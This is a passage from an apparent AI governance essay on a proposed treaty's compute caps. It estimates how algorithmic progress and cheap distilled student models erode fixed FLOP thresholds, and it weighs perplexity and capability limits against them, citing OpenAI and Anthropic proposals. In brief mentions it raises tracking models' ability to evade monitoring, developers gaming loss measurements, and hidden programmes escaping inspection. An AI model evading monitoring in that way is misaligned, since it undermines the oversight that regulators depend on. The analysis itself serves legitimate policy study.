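### How quickly a fixed cap wears away

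Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If C is the compute needed today, L is the limit and r is the yearly factor, the time until a run fits under the limit is

t = ln(C / L) / ln r

The compute needed to train a base model as good as Qwen2.5-32B, C, was 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in September 2024. The table shows how long after that date C would take to fall to each limit.

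| Yearly fall in compute needed | Falls to 10²⁴ FLOP after | Falls to 10²² FLOP after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times, the historical estimate | 1.1 years | 5.3 years |
| 2 times | 1.8 years | 8.5 years |
| 1.3 times | 4.8 years | 22 years |

At the historical rate, anyone could train such a model without reporting it by early 2030. The last row shows what the research ban would have to achieve for a fixed limit to last two decades. These dates are uncertain because the estimate averages over uneven progress. By the draft's figures, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary gains. Some recent gains also came from training on text written by stronger models, and a halt would remove that source.

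The hardware limit becomes less effective in the same way. To keep preventing the same abilities, it would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and then to consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting research.

The limits would not fall automatically. The head of the technical body could lower them at once in an emergency, but only for 30 days. A permanent change would need the Executive Council's approval, and either the United States or China could block it. A government whose companies benefited from the existing limits would have a reason to block it.

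Even if the limits did fall, they would affect new base models much more than distillation. The threshold would have to be about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to require approval for DeepSeek's student, and below 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to require it for s1. A single H100 running at 40% of peak speed can perform 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a little over three hours, and no inspectorate could supervise every run of that size. Falling caps are therefore a sensible response to better algorithms, but only control over weights and traces would do much about students that take so little compute to train.

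### Whether many small copies add up

A large number of small models working together may be harmful even if one alone is not. Sixteen H100s running a 32B student at 10% of peak speed could generate about 25,000 tokens per second, or roughly 400,000 traces a day at 5,355 tokens each. A group could therefore have the student attempt the same problem a great many times.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

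P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.1%, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three thousand give 95%. The group also needs a way to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy if the output is a program that must pass a test but hard if it is a laboratory procedure that nobody has tried.

Long tasks can also benefit. If a model gets each action right 95% of the time, detecting every failure and allowing one retry raises that rate to 99.75%, and raises the chance of completing a 32-action task from 19% to 92%. This assumes that failures do no lasting damage and that the retry is independent of the first try. Independence is an optimistic assumption for copies of the same model, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

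A thousand copies of a student model contain no more knowledge than one, because they all have the same parameters. They can, however, do more work in fields where results are easy to check, such as programming and some kinds of hacking.

AI research is partly such a field, so the copies could weaken the treaty itself. Scher and colleagues expect the research ban to be verifiable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments can interview them and protect whistleblowers. If a few people could do the research by directing many copies of a capable model, governments would have fewer people to interview. A 32B student is probably too weak to be used this way, but a larger open-weight model might not be.

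### Limits on measured capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer a rule based on what a model can do, which would seem to avoid these problems because it would apply however little compute was used in training. They reject such a rule because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and they consider compute a usable substitute.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), has since suggested another substitute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy loss used in the scaling formulas for pretraining. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below certain levels of perplexity until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would also use other measurements. *OpenAI proposes "common limits"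 for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal in full.

A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* put the idea in more general terms. According to Downes (2026), it calls for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people and for proof of sufficient safeguards before each further step. Downes dismisses this as a fancy way of having no limits.

A limit on perplexity has two advantages over a limit on FLOP. It still applies if better algorithms reach the same perplexity with less compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR commentator who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Developers can also forecast perplexity before a training run and monitor it during the run, which partly answers the objection that abilities are unpredictable.

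Perplexity per token can mislead when comparing models from different companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity per token look lower. Suppose one model averages four characters per token with a loss of 2.0 per token, and another averages three with a loss of 1.5. The second looks better, but both have a loss of 0.5 per character. Measuring loss per character on an agreed set of texts would remove this problem.

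What happens after pretraining is harder to deal with. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply of 4 December, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

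| Model | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 |
| GPT-4.5, with a lower loss than o3 | 137 |
| o1, with almost the same loss as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | 149 |

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the measured loss worse without weakening the model. The third is that the limit would push companies towards more RL, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the delay to find better training methods.

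Evidence from open-weight models suggests how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity and found that their ability still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially once companies can improve only the later stages of training.

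A more basic weakness for distilled students is that perplexity describes the base model, before it is fine-tuned on a teacher's traces. By this measure, Qwen2.5-32B is equally capable before and after distillation, even though its AIME 2024 score rises from about 17% to 73%. A limit on perplexity would restrict distillation during pretraining, which the FLOP count partly misses, but would exempt nearly all the low-compute students described here.

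Kaplan also proposes tracking a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, according to 凤凰网. Good tests of finished models would detect what a student model had gained from its teacher, but Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, argues that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role governments expect. Anthropic's index is also hard for outsiders to check. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, the index adapts the public Epoch Capabilities Index but relies mostly on internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

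A hidden programme would not submit its model for testing, and inspectors cannot measure a model's ability without having the model. They can, however, look for chips, power use and purchases. Capability limits therefore suit developers who cooperate, but compute limits are still needed to find those who do not.

Capability tests could affect a hidden programme earlier in the chain. Governments could require companies to test a model before publishing its weights or selling access that reveals its reasoning, and forbid both above a fixed level of dangerous ability. Hidden programmes would then have to train their next student models using weaker teachers and older base models. Regulators would not need to predict a model's abilities, because the company would already have trained it, and the rule would apply to a few dozen known developers instead of everyone with a server. It would not affect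 weights that people have already downloaded.
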